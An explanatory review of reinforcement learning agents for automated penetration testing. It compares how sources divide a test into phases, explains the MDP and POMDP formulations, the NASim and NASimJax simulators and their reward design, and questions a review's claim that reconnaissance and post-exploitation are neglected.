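# Reinforcement learning agents for automated penetration testing: which attack phases they cover and which they neglect

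## Penetration testing, its phases and reinforcement learning

A penetration test is a simulated attack on a computer system, which the owner authorises to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Skilled testers do most of the work by hand, using software tools for individual steps. Since about 2018, researchers have also tried using reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error, to choose the steps. Most of these agents have attacked only simulated networks.

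Much of this literature cites the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide defines a penetration test as one in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. Most tests look for combinations of weaknesses, on one machine or several, that give more access than any single weakness would. Unlike a vulnerability scan, which reports that a weakness may exist, a penetration test confirms the weakness by exploiting it.

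Teams that build British government services must carry out penetration tests, and should do so frequently during the build, according to the government's guidance page *Vulnerability and penetration testing*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a quality scheme for testing companies. According to NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing*, the scheme serves central government departments, public bodies and the operators of critical national infrastructure. The client gets a written report that describes the weaknesses, rates the risk of each and advises how to fix them. NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard* has a separate section on how to write these reports.

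Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* that a test that finds nothing does not prove that a system is secure, because nobody can list every possible vulnerability. They add that the result holds only for the time of the test, because people keep finding new weaknesses and changing configurations. Frequent repetition would help, but testing is slow, needs scarce experts and can damage the systems under test. For these reasons, Scarfone and colleagues suggest that testing once a year may be enough. Much of the case for automation is that it could make more frequent testing practical.

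### A test on a small office network

An imaginary accounting firm has a dozen staff computers, a public web server and a file server that holds client records. A firewall lets people on the Internet reach only the web server. The firm wants to know whether an outsider could get to the records, so it hires two testers and tells them almost nothing about the network. This is a black-box test. In a white-box test the testers would get full information in advance, and in a grey-box test they would get some of it.

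A penetration test begins with planning, before any attack. The firm and the testers agree in writing which machines are in scope, what hours the testers may work and what they must leave alone.

The next phase is reconnaissance, in which the testers gather information about a target before attacking it, from public sources or by probing. They read the firm's web pages, note the names of staff and work out which Internet addresses belong to the firm. In the discovery phase, they look for the network's hosts (individual machines), services (programs that accept connections from other machines) and weaknesses. Here one host responds, the web server, which runs an old version of a program with a publicly known flaw. The boundary between reconnaissance and discovery is partly arbitrary, since both can involve probing the same addresses.

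Exploitation means using a weakness to gain access to a host. The testers use the flaw to get into the web server, but only with an ordinary user's rights.

Everything they do from that moment on is post-exploitation. First they find a second flaw, in a program running on the server, and use it to obtain administrator rights. Moving from limited to higher rights on a host already entered is called privilege escalation. They then return temporarily to discovery, because from the server they can scan the internal network that the firewall had hidden. A password left on the server works on a staff computer, and from there they reach the file server. Going from one compromised host to others in the same network is called lateral movement. The attack path is the whole sequence of hosts and steps, from the Internet through the web server and the staff computer to the records.

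A criminal would probably go on to persistence (keeping a way back in) and data exfiltration (copying the records out). Testers do these things under tight rules or not at all. The *Post Exploitation* chapter of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, a widely used methodology, forbids any method of keeping access that could cause downtime unless the client has consented in writing. Testers may not download legally regulated data to their own machines, and show only proof that they could have opened it. They also log every change and reverse what they can. The accounting firm then receives a report that describes the attack path and lists repairs in order of urgency.

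### Phase lists differ

The account above divides the work in one way, but Scarfone and colleagues note that there are many acceptable ways to group the actions of a test, and Becker and colleagues state that no standard taxonomy of phases exists. This variety causes problems because authors don't use the same words for the same things.

The original NIST guide divides penetration testing into four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Discovery has two parts. The first, information gathering and scanning, includes what other authors call reconnaissance. In the second, testers compare their findings with databases of known vulnerabilities. The attack phase includes the first break-in, privilege escalation and the use of a compromised machine to reach further systems. Testers return to discovery whenever they find a new part of the network. Reporting runs alongside all the other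 phases.

Curtis and Eisty (2025), in *The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing*, a systematic review of 58 studies, also attribute four stages to the NIST guide, but theirs differ from the guide's: preparation and reconnaissance, discovery and vulnerability analysis, exploitation, and reporting and remediation. They move information gathering from discovery to the first stage and narrow the broad attack phase to "exploitation", which they describe as an attempt to breach systems. They cite two later papers beside the guide, and the rewording may have come from one of those. Their abstract calls current models underdeveloped for post-exploitation, but their scheme has no stage for what happens after the breach, so they could not have classified any paper under it. They also count studies of attack paths under discovery, even though an attack path like the one through the accounting firm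 consists largely of break-ins and movement between machines.

Two experimental studies each divide penetration testing into five phases. Simon, Libin and Mees (2025), in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, list reconnaissance, vulnerability scanning, exploitation, privilege escalation and documentation. They leave out lateral movement, although they define the term when they discuss another group's simulator. The omission fits their own simulated network, in which the agent gains deeper access to hosts without moving between them. Becker and colleagues, most of them at the German research centre DFKI, list planning, information gathering, exploitation attempt, post-exploitation and reporting. Their post-exploitation phase covers whatever an attacker does after gaining access, such as contacting new systems or installing software to keep a foothold.

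The Penetration Testing Execution Standard draws the sharpest line between gaining access and what follows. Its *Exploitation* chapter limits that phase to establishing access, and a separate phase covers the machine's value and its usefulness for going further. Dartmouth's lecture slides, *Pen testing; IDS/IPS; network scanning*, list the standard's seven stages and put privilege escalation under post-exploitation.

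| Source | Phases | Privilege escalation | Lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarfone and colleagues | Planning, discovery, attack, reporting | Attack | Attack, with a return to discovery |
| Curtis and Eisty | Preparation and reconnaissance, discovery and vulnerability analysis, exploitation, reporting and remediation | No stage named | No stage named; attack-path studies count as discovery |
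| Simon and colleagues | Reconnaissance, vulnerability scanning, exploitation, privilege escalation, documentation | Its own phase | Not in the list |
| Becker and colleagues | Planning, information gathering, exploitation attempt, post-exploitation, reporting | Post-exploitation, by implication | Post-exploitation |
| Penetration Testing Execution Standard | Seven stages, with post-exploitation between exploitation and reporting | Post-exploitation | Post-exploitation |

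Newer papers still disagree on how to divide penetration testing into phases. *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into two groups, reconnaissance for all scans and exploitation for everything else, including privilege escalation. Three of the same researchers had given privilege escalation a separate phase only months before. Papers on penetration testers built from large language models also differ. *APT-Agent* (2026) has three phases, the last of which combines post-exploitation and exfiltration, and *PentestEval* (2025) rearranges the Penetration Testing Execution Standard into two phases of three stages each. Only *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats privilege escalation and lateral movement as two separate phases.

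### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to get higher numbers, without ever being shown the right move. For the accounting firm, the environment would be the office network, or more likely a simulation of it.

A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, including which hosts exist, what they run, and which of them the agent has entered and with what rights. An action is a move the agent can make, such as scanning the web server or trying a particular exploit on it. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is positive for results the designers want and negative for anything they want to penalize. Becker and colleagues, for example, gave 100 for a fully compromised host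 and subtracted 1 for a scan and 3 for an exploit. They gave no reward for information itself, though they remark that rewarding it would be reasonable.

The policy is the learned rule by which the agent picks its next action. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of all rewards over one attempt at the task, with later rewards counting for less. This is discounting. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

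G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If every action in the office has a reward of −1 and opening the file server adds 100, then with γ = 0.9 an attack that succeeds on its sixth action has a return of about 54, and one that needs ten actions has a return of about 32. With γ = 1, the returns would be 94 and 90. Discounting therefore favours short attacks, but it also makes distant rewards hard to learn from.

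To learn which actions bring reward, the agent has to try some whose results it doesn't yet know. Often it acts at random some fraction of the time, and that fraction shrinks as training goes on. Textbooks call the alternative, repeating actions that have already brought reward, "exploitation", which readers of these papers need to distinguish from the security term.

Most agents in this field use one of two kinds of learning method. Value-based methods estimate the expected return from taking action a in state s, written Q(s, a), and choose the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning keeps these estimates in a table. After each step, it moves the old estimate partway towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network.

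Actor-critic methods directly train a policy (the actor) alongside an estimate of the return expected from each state (the critic). When an action does better than the critic estimated, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again. A3C does this with many copies of the agent in parallel, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far a single update can change the policy. In *NASimJax*, Simon and colleagues call PPO the de facto choice for penetration testing.

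### Full and partial sight of the network

The standard mathematical model for such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice in which the agent sees the full state. Simon, Libin and Mees write it as a tuple, here with s₀ for the starting state:

⟨S, A, P, R, s₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s, a) is the reward, and γ is the discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

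A real tester doesn't see the full state. At the start of the office test the file server is just as vulnerable as it will be an hour later, but the testers don't know that it exists. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) captures this by adding two elements:

⟨S, A, P, R, Ω, O, s₀, γ⟩

Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The agent receives only the observation, which may fit many networks. It therefore needs memory, either a record of what it has seen or a belief, b(s), that assigns a probability to every possible state. The policy π(a | b) then maps beliefs to actions.

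The choice between the two models affects the early phases of a test. In an MDP version of the office, the agent would know every machine and service from the first step, so a scan would reveal nothing new. Simon and colleagues report that most earlier work with simulated networks used MDPs.

### Which phases have agents learned?

Curtis and Eisty conclude that research concentrates on discovery and exploitation and gives less attention to reconnaissance and post-exploitation. Whether they are right depends on which steps agents have learned to take in a test and on how reviewers label those steps.

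Suppose an agent breaks into a firm's web server, gains administrator rights there and works its way to the file server. Curtis and Eisty would probably classify the study under discovery, because it concerns an attack path, and perhaps under exploitation too. On the original NIST list, nearly all of the agent's work counts as attack. On the Penetration Testing Execution Standard's list, only the first break-in is exploitation, and most of what follows is post-exploitation. Two reviewers could therefore read the experiment correctly and still report different coverage. One using Curtis and Eisty's list would record nothing after the breach, while one using the Standard's would report that the agent spends most of its time in post-exploitation.

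The start of a test has the same problem. *NASimJax* counts every scan as reconnaissance, even scans of machines deep inside the network, whereas Scarfone and colleagues group scanning with the search of public sources under discovery. By a stricter definition than the one in *NASimJax*, an agent that has scanned thousands of simulated hosts but never read a web page has done hardly any reconnaissance.

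## How a network attack is modelled as a decision problem

An agent can learn only the steps that its model of an attack contains. If the model has no action for finding new hosts, for example, the agent cannot learn to find them. Before training begins, researchers therefore partly determine which attack phases the agent can cover by defining the states, actions, observations and rewards.

### Planning with incomplete knowledge

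Researchers used planning before they tried learning. According to Hoffmann's *Simulated Penetration Testing* (2015), Core Security, a company that makes penetration testing tools, began using classical planning commercially in 2010. A classical planner starts from a fully known state, treats the result of every action as certain, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. To get a known state, Core Security's tool first ran extensive scans and assumed that each host had its most plausible configuration. The planner then considered only exploits. Hoffmann points out that with a single target host, this is the same problem as finding the shortest route on a map.

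In *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (2013), Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann object to scanning everything first because scans take time, create network traffic and still leave some uncertainty. They wanted a planner that, like a human attacker, scans only when the result could change what it does next.

They had in mind a tool that tests the same network at regular intervals. Its operators know which hosts exist and how they connect, because this seldom changes. They don't know exactly what runs on each host, because users install and update software themselves. The model therefore takes the network map as given and treats the configurations as uncertain. This removes part of the discovery phase, and the authors state that their model needs no actions for finding hosts. Its actions are tests of a host's configuration, exploits, and an action that ends the attack.

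An exploit in this model is not a gamble. It works if the target has the right configuration and fails otherwise, and a second attempt gives the same result as the first. What the attacker doesn't know is which configuration the target has, so the natural thing to track is a belief. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

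The sum gives the probability of each state the action could have led to. O gives more weight to states that would have produced the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Sarraute and colleagues illustrate this with a host that has eight equally likely configurations. A scan of the operating system rules out four of them and raises the other four from 1/8 to 1/4. A scan for one particular service leaves six configurations at 1/6 if the service responds and two at 1/2 if it doesn't. An exploit that works on only one of the eight also provides information when it fails, leaving seven configurations at 1/7. Because scans and exploits both change the belief, the planner can mix them freely and need not finish one phase before starting the next. In one of their examples, the planner finds the most promising service open and immediately tries the exploit most likely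 to work, skipping the operating-system scan because the extra information would not justify running it.

The belief also captures links between exploits. *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, a 2012 conference paper by Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, describes a host that may run two programs. Each program is absent, present but safe, or present and vulnerable, and a protection mechanism that blocks both exploits may be on or off. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 configurations. The model adds one state for a host under the attacker's control and one for the end of the attack, for a total of 20 states.

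Gaining access to this host earns a reward of 100, and every action subtracts 10. Once a scan has found the first program, the exploit for the second has about a 20% chance of success, so its expected value is 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10 and it is worth trying. If the exploit for the first program has already failed, however, the protection mechanism is probably on. The second exploit's chance of success then falls to about 5% and its expected value to −5, so the best policy is to give up.

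The weakest part of the model is the starting belief. The authors assume perfect knowledge at the time of the last test, after which each program has a fixed probability each day of moving to a newer version. In the example, the protection mechanism was off at the last test, but the probability that it is on 30 days later is above 70%. The authors estimated the daily probabilities themselves and call the update model unrealistic. Three years later, Hoffmann still considers it a wide open question where to get a starting belief.

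### Why exact solutions do not scale

If each of M hosts can have C configurations, the network can have about Cᴹ states, and the belief needs a probability for each. In the simplest experiments of the 2013 paper, each host contributed only three possibilities, so eight hosts gave 3⁸ = 6,561 states, plus one for the end of the attack. The file describing this problem took up 71 megabytes, and the solver ran out of memory while reading it. The computer had only 3 gigabytes of memory, but more would not help much, because every additional host triples the number of states.

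The 2012 paper by Sarraute and colleagues gets around this by dividing the network into parts. Their method considers the possible routes through each part and chooses which host to attack first in each subnetwork (a group of hosts that can all communicate directly). It solves a POMDP for only one host at a time. The reward for breaking into a host includes the value of whatever lies behind it, so the plan for attacking a web server with no value of its own still takes account of the file server beyond it. On networks of up to six hosts, where they could also solve the complete problem, the method lost about 2% of the value of the attack on average and 14% at worst. With around 100 hosts and 100 exploits, it took less than 37 seconds.

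POMDP planning at a realistic size was therefore possible in 2012, at least in simulation. But the method still needed a map of the network and a precise account of what every action does to every configuration. It also covered little of post-exploitation beyond movement to further hosts. The single-host model has no privilege escalation, although the paper notes that each level of rights could be represented as a separate copy of the host.

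### Why researchers turned to learning

*Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2018), an honours thesis at the University of Queensland, argues for reinforcement learning mainly on the grounds that planners need a precise account of every action. Software and exploits change constantly, so someone would have to keep testing each exploit against many systems to maintain a planner's model. A reinforcement learning agent needs only a description of the state, a list of actions and a reward, and learns by trial and error what the actions do.

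Trial and error takes very many attempts, so Schwartz wrote a simulator to make them fast. It ran about 17,000 actions per second even on the largest networks tested for speed, which had 480 hosts. Between two virtual machines, Schwartz measured about four scans per second, and a single exploit took three to five seconds.

Using a simulator weakens the original argument, because someone still has to specify the outcomes it uses to compute whether an exploit works. By default, Schwartz drew success probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 from a distribution based on published ratings of how difficult common exploits are. The agent doesn't see these numbers, but its policy depends on them. Learning in a simulator thus moves the model of outcomes from the planner to the simulator, and only training on real machines would make it unnecessary.

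Learning also avoids the need to list every state. In Schwartz's formulation, the agent may know that a service is present, know that it is absent, or not know. With 16 hosts and five possible services on each, this alone allows 3⁸⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁸. A Q-learning table stores only the states the agent has visited, and a neural network can estimate values for unvisited states.

### States, actions and observations in NASim and NASimJax

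Schwartz and Hanna Kurniawati released a version of this program in 2019 as the Network Attack Simulator (NASim), which became the most widely used simulator in the field. NASimJax, the 2026 successor by Simon and colleagues, keeps NASim's basic task but changes how the network is represented so that training can run on graphics processors.

In NASimJax, the state has two parts. The first is a connectivity matrix, a table of 1s and 0s that records which subnetworks can communicate. The accounting firm's network could look like this:

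| From / to | Internet | Public zone | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Public zone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Office | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 0 in the first row forces an outsider to go through the web server in the public zone. The matrix also holds firewall rules for individual services, so one subnetwork may reach another through some services but not others. Schwartz's simulator already had such a matrix and rules, but kept them outside the state, which recorded only what the attacker knew about each host.

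The second part of the state in NASimJax is a list of features for every host:

- its subnetwork
- whether the agent can reach it
- whether the agent has discovered it
- the agent's access (none, an ordinary user's rights or full administrator rights)
- its operating system
- its vulnerable services
- its vulnerable processes (programs running on the host that can serve for privilege escalation)

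The only parts of the state that can change during an attack are reachability, discovery and access. The state therefore records how far the agent has got through a fixed network, but it cannot represent anything an attacker might install, alter or copy on the way.

NASimJax has six types of action. Four are scans, which reveal a host's operating system, its services, its processes, or the other hosts that can be found from it. The other two are exploits and privilege escalation. Lateral movement has no action of its own, so when the agent attacks a staff computer from the web server, it uses the same type of action as when it first broke in from the Internet.

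Every action names a host, and every exploit or escalation also names an operating system and a vulnerable service or process. The number of actions is

|A| = hosts × (scan types + operating systems × (services + processes))

Simon and colleagues use two operating systems, three services and three processes. For 16 hosts this gives

16 × (4 + 2 × (3 + 3)) = 16 × 16 = 256

and for 40 hosts it gives 40 × 16 = 640.

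| Type of action | 16 hosts | 40 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 64 | 160 |
| Exploits | 96 | 240 |
| Privilege escalations | 96 | 240 |
| Total | 256 | 640 |

Growth in the number of hosts is only part of the problem. If the 16-host network had six services and six processes, the total would rise from 256 to 448, and all the new actions would be exploits and escalations. A more realistic range of software thus makes the attacking steps a larger share of the choices, unless the designers also add new kinds of scan. (Much of the work on attack paths deals with ways to handle large action spaces.)

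The agent in NASimJax never sees the state itself. After each action it receives only the action's result, the action's type, and one of four signals: success, a connection error, a permission error or an undefined error. If it scans the web server's services and then attacks a staff computer, the second observation contains nothing about the web server. Simon and colleagues therefore add the accumulated results of earlier actions to each new observation. This record replaces the explicit belief in the work of Sarraute and colleagues. No one has to supply starting probabilities, but the agent has to learn what the record implies about the hosts it hasn't scanned.

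NASim is less strict. Partial observation is the default, but full observation is an option. Even under partial observation, the agent gets the address of every host through its list of actions, as NASim's *Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations* acknowledges. The developers did this to keep the number of actions fixed, and they admit that a real tester may have to discover hosts along the way. NASim's coverage of phases has also changed. The version in Schwartz's thesis had one type of scan and no privilege escalation, which was added only in September 2020, according to the release notes in NASim's *A simple and fast simulator for remote network pen-testing* (2020). Experiments run in different versions of NASim may therefore cover different phases.

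NASimJax differs from the thesis in another way that affects the early phases. Schwartz trained an agent on one network and then tested it on the same network. Simon and colleagues generate a new network for each episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. They call this a contextual POMDP. The context c is the particular network, drawn at random from a distribution p(c) and hidden from the agent, and the aim is to maximise the expected return over all such networks:

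E over c ~ p(c) of [ E over π of [ G | c ] ]

The generator makes each of these networks solvable by putting at least one vulnerable service in every subnetwork, and at least one vulnerable service and one vulnerable process on every sensitive host (a host the agent has to capture). This makes solve rates comparable between networks, but the agent never encounters a network where it should conclude that no attack path exists.

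An episode ends when the agent has the required rights on all sensitive hosts or reaches the step limit. The limit is 300 steps for the smaller networks and 500 for networks of 40 hosts.

### What the reward pays for

In the NASimJax experiments, each scan subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, and each exploit or privilege escalation subtracts 3. A scan adds 1 for each new host it discovers, and a successful escalation on a sensitive host adds 50. No other action adds to the reward.

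Suppose that the accounting firm's file server is the only sensitive host. A competent attack might go as follows.

| Step | Action | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scan for hosts, finding the web server | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Scan the web server's operating system | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | Scan the web server's services | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | Exploit the web server | −3 | −5 |
| 5 | Scan for hosts, finding a staff computer and the file server | −1 + 2 = 1 | −4 |
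| 6 | Scan the file server's operating system | −1 | −5 |
| 7 | Scan the file server's services | −1 | −6 |
| 8 | Exploit the file server | −3 | −9 |
| 9 | Scan the file server's processes | −1 | −10 |
| 10 | Escalate privileges on the file server | −3 + 50 = 47 | 37 |

The agent gains 1 point overall from the two host scans, loses 5 on the five configuration scans, and loses 6 on the two exploits. Almost its entire gain comes from the last step, privilege escalation. In the terms of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, an agent in NASimJax therefore gets its main reward for a post-exploitation step and loses points on every exploit.

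The agent still has reason to learn the earlier steps, because it is trained to maximise the return from the whole episode. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Simon and colleagues used in most of their training, the final 47 points are still worth about 45 at the first step. Apart from the small bonus for finding hosts, the earlier phases have value only as a means to the last one. A scan that neither finds a host nor helps the agent reach a sensitive one loses a point, however useful its result might be in a report to the client.

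The benefit of scanning depends on the penalty for trying a wrong exploit. If only one of six possible exploits works on a host, an agent that tries them in random order needs 3.5 attempts on average, at a penalty of 3 each, or 10.5 in total. An agent that first scans the operating system and the services incurs a penalty of 2 for the scans and 3 for the right exploit, or 5 in total. Simon and colleagues chose the 3:1 ratio of exploit to scan penalties to discourage agents from skipping the scans.

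Their training may partly undo this. To avoid wasted steps, they block actions against hosts that the agent hasn't discovered or can't reach, as well as exploits and escalations that don't fit the host's combination of operating system and software. Their wording suggests that the block uses the host's true configuration, even if the agent hasn't scanned it. If so, the agent can't choose a wrong exploit for the host in the example. It loses 3 without scanning and 5 with scanning, so it does better by skipping both scans.

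Other researchers set very different penalties and rewards. In Schwartz's experiments, a scan and an exploit each carried a penalty of 1, and a sensitive host was worth 10. In the large test network of the 2012 paper by Sarraute and colleagues, an operating system scan carried a penalty of 50, five times that of an exploit, and the two valuable hosts were worth 9,000 and 5,000. Sarraute and colleagues based these figures on Core Security's practical experience. An agent that rarely scans may therefore be responding sensibly to the values its designers chose, and comparing how often agents scan in different studies is of little use unless those values are similar.

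### Attack graphs and tool output

Many researchers have the agent search an attack graph instead of exploring a simulated network. The graph shows which attack steps can follow others. Each step has preconditions, such as access to the web server, and results, such as access to a staff computer, which may be preconditions for other steps. In a simple version, the agent's state is its current node in the graph, and its actions are the connections leading from that node.

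*A Layered Reference Model for Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning* (Cody, 2022) compares the main ways to generate attack graphs. The earliest methods list the possible states of the network, so the graph can grow as 2ⁿ for n hosts. Later methods assume that an attacker never loses a right once gained, which reduces the growth to n³, n² or n log n, depending on the method. For 20 hosts, 2ⁿ is about a million and n² is 400.

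Somebody has to find out which hosts can communicate, and which weaknesses they have, before a program can draw the graph, so reconnaissance and most of discovery are finished before the agent starts. The agent learns to choose a route, which involves exploitation and lateral movement but no search for information. Cody lists 12 studies of reinforcement learning for penetration testing. Five use graphs from MulVAL, a program that uses logical rules to derive possible attacks, and the other seven use a model of the network, as NASim does. Cody describes the task in eight of the 12 as "pathing", meaning getting from one point in the network to another.

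Cody thinks a complete attack graph is a poor starting point. A tester needs a few realistic paths, and generating every possible path first is harder than finding those few. The agent must then look for the realistic paths among all the others. Keeping the graph accurate as the network changes is also a problem. Many researchers take their probabilities and rewards from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public scale for rating known vulnerabilities. Cody repeats the criticism that this biases the model towards known weaknesses.

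Cody proposes separating the work into four layers: the real network, generating the graph, constructing an MDP, and learning. The third layer is the most relevant to phase coverage. It starts with a generic MDP, then adds obstacles such as firewalls, then the habits of a particular kind of attacker, and finally a task. Researchers could build several MDPs from one graph, with one rewarding access to a host and another rewarding a good route for taking data out. Cody and colleagues have built an MDP of the second kind, in the only one of the 12 studies whose task is exfiltration. Covering a missing phase may therefore require a different reward and some additions to the model, but not necessarily a new learning method.

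An agent could also build its own picture of the network. Cody describes designs in which the agent uses a formal language to operate software tools that interact with the network. The agent must then learn the network's structure from the tools' output, whereas an attack graph would supply it from the start. This is closer to what human testers do in the discovery phase, but harder to combine with standard learning methods. Schwartz assumed a known network map because most reinforcement learning methods are designed for a state description of fixed size, and without the map the description would grow whenever the agent found a new host.

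C-CyberBattleSim is a simulator that bases its scenarios on real vulnerability databases. According to its *POMDP Formulation*, the agent starts with control of a single node and has to discover the others through its actions. But the simulator supplies every result in a ready-made form, so the agent doesn't have to interpret raw tool output.

### What an MDP loses

Of the 12 studies in Cody's list, 11 use an MDP, mainly because MDPs are far easier to solve than POMDPs and need less information. Hoffmann shows how to turn a POMDP into an MDP by deleting the hosts' configurations from the state and giving each exploit a fixed probability of success, equal to the chance that a typical target has the right configuration. Security companies already collect such statistics.

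This conversion removes scans, because the state no longer contains anything for them to reveal. It also fixes the probabilities for the whole attack. In the example with the two programs and the protection mechanism, the second exploit would keep its 20% chance of success after the first had failed, so the agent would spend 10 on an attempt that is actually worth only 5.

A more serious consequence, according to Hoffmann, is that an agent can get into any host for which it has an exploit simply by repeating the exploit. Suppose an exploit has a 30% chance of success because 30% of similar hosts are vulnerable. Against any one host, it will either always work or never work. In the MDP, however, each attempt succeeds or fails independently, so the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Hoffmann's remedy is to allow each exploit only once per host, which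 stops the repetition but doesn't restore the links between exploits. Schwartz's simulator has the same weakness when a user turns on random outcomes, since it then also treats each attempt as independent.

Some MDPs keep scanning. Schwartz's state describes what the attacker knows, so a scan changes it from "unknown" to "present" or "absent". But the agent meets the same network in every episode and eventually learns which exploit works on which host. From then on, a scan lowers its reward by a point and gives it no useful information, so the highest-scoring policy is to go straight to the exploits. A POMDP with a single fixed network has the same problem, because the agent can memorise the network even if it never sees the full state. Scanning stays useful only if the agent can neither see the configurations nor predict them from earlier episodes, which is why it matters that NASimJax generates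 a new network each time.

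## The finding that reconnaissance and post-exploitation are neglected

The claim that research neglects reconnaissance and post-exploitation comes mainly from a December 2025 review by Curtis and Eisty, who counted papers by phase. Their counts support the claim fairly well for reconnaissance but not at all for post-exploitation, though that part may still be true for other reasons.

### How Curtis and Eisty counted

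Curtis and Eisty searched four databases for papers that mention both penetration testing and some form of AI. IEEE Xplore returned 126 results, Scopus 67, Springer Link 19 and the ACM Digital Library 9, for a total of 221. They removed 82 duplicates and kept 58 of the remaining 139. To qualify, a paper had to be in English and peer-reviewed, concern the security of systems or networks, and help answer at least one of the review's four research questions.

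They then tagged each paper with every phase it addressed, choosing from preparation, discovery, exploitation and reporting. They set aside four papers as too broad or conceptual. Of the remaining 54, 42 (78%) used reinforcement learning, although the abstract gives the figure as 77% and applies it to all 58 papers. Only four papers used large language models.

Most papers addressed a single phase. Discovery had the most, followed by exploitation. Preparation, which includes reconnaissance, had seven papers, and reporting had five.

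### The case for neglect

These counts cover every kind of AI, but they still limit how many reinforcement learning papers could have addressed each phase. Seven papers addressed preparation, so at least 35 of the 42 reinforcement learning papers (83%) did not. Five papers addressed reporting, and one of them describes PenHeal, a tool that uses language models to find weaknesses and recommend repairs. At most four of the five can therefore have used reinforcement learning, so at least 38 of the 42 reinforcement learning papers did not address reporting.

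The tagging method also tended to inflate the small categories, because a paper on the whole process received all four tags and so counts among both the seven and the five. At most five papers can have covered the whole process, and if any did, fewer than seven focused on preparation in particular. Curtis and Eisty found only one tool, PenHeal, that explicitly addresses the last phase, so the other four papers presumably touch on reporting in passing.

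The best argument that post-exploitation is neglected rests on the depth of the work rather than the number of papers. *Automated Post-Exploitation Attack Chain Exploration* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that starts with an ordinary user's access to a Unix machine and searches for sequences of steps that lead to higher privileges or particular files. It models a single machine, using nine types of object, 30 kinds of fact and 19 kinds of action. On five virtual machines with known weaknesses, the shortest sequences it found were five to nine steps long.

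In NASimJax, privilege escalation takes a single action, and a host has only three levels of access. Ying and colleagues criticise earlier models for treating a host as one node with a few attributes, because such a model can't represent how an attacker's abilities grow after the break-in. Two of the works they cite for this are reinforcement learning studies. If they are right, an agent could escalate its privileges repeatedly in simulation and still learn very little of what a tester does on a real machine.

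Persistence and data exfiltration appear to be even rarer. Only one of the 12 reinforcement learning studies on Cody's list had exfiltration as its task.

### What the counts cannot show

Curtis and Eisty's review identifies preparation and reporting as the underexplored phases in its results and conclusion. Only the abstract lists post-exploitation as underexplored, and their scheme has no stage for it. The claim may reflect their general impression from reading the papers, which could be correct, but the abstract can't be cited as evidence of a measured gap in post-exploitation because they didn't measure one.

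The missing category also affects the other figures. Curtis and Eisty say that discovery leads partly because so many studies use reinforcement learning to optimise attack paths, which they call a dense cluster in a single subdomain. They don't give the cluster's size, but eight of the 12 studies on Cody's list deal with paths. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) devote a review to path planning, *A Survey on Penetration Path Planning in Automated Penetration Testing*, and call it a core task of automated penetration testing.

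Curtis and Eisty counted every study of attack paths under discovery and had no category for post-exploitation. Adding one as a fifth category might change the ranking considerably. Nobody outside the project can recalculate it yet, because Curtis and Eisty are sharing their data only privately until a publisher accepts the paper.

The count for reconnaissance is more reliable, but it depends on a rule that Curtis and Eisty don't state for when a paper counts as addressing a phase. They describe the first stage as collecting system and network information. Many reinforcement learning agents do this by scanning, so a literal reading should have produced far more than seven papers. Curtis and Eisty evidently put most scanning under discovery, or ignored it. Some of the researchers they reviewed would disagree. Van Hoang and colleagues, for example, present their A3C agent in *Leveraging Deep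 Reinforcement Learning for Automating Penetration Testing* (2022) as automating both reconnaissance and exploitation. Curtis and Eisty also report no test of whether two people would assign the same tags.

Their search is also limited by date, since the Scopus query covers only 2021 to 2024. The other three queries have no stated year limit, but the newest study in the reference list is from September 2024, so the review probably describes the field as it stood in 2024. This matters most for language models, because Curtis and Eisty found four papers that used them, whereas He and colleagues surveyed 81 from 2023 to 2026.

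The search terms could have excluded some work on post-exploitation. Three of the four queries require the phrase "penetration testing" or a close variant. They would not find a paper about "privilege escalation", "lateral movement" or "red teaming" that never used such a phrase. Curtis and Eisty acknowledge that they may have missed studies that use other terminology. The omission would be largest for phases with their own names, including most of post-exploitation.

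### Where others draw the line

Simon and Mees (2024), in their survey *SoK*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about post-exploitation. Of the 11 agents they compare, six ran only in simulators, four ran only on real machines, and one, GAIL-PT, ran in both. They say all the papers on real machines focus on post-exploitation, by which they mean lateral movement, privilege escalation and further information gathering after the first foothold. They explain that most researchers pick one part of a penetration test because real machines are harder to work with.

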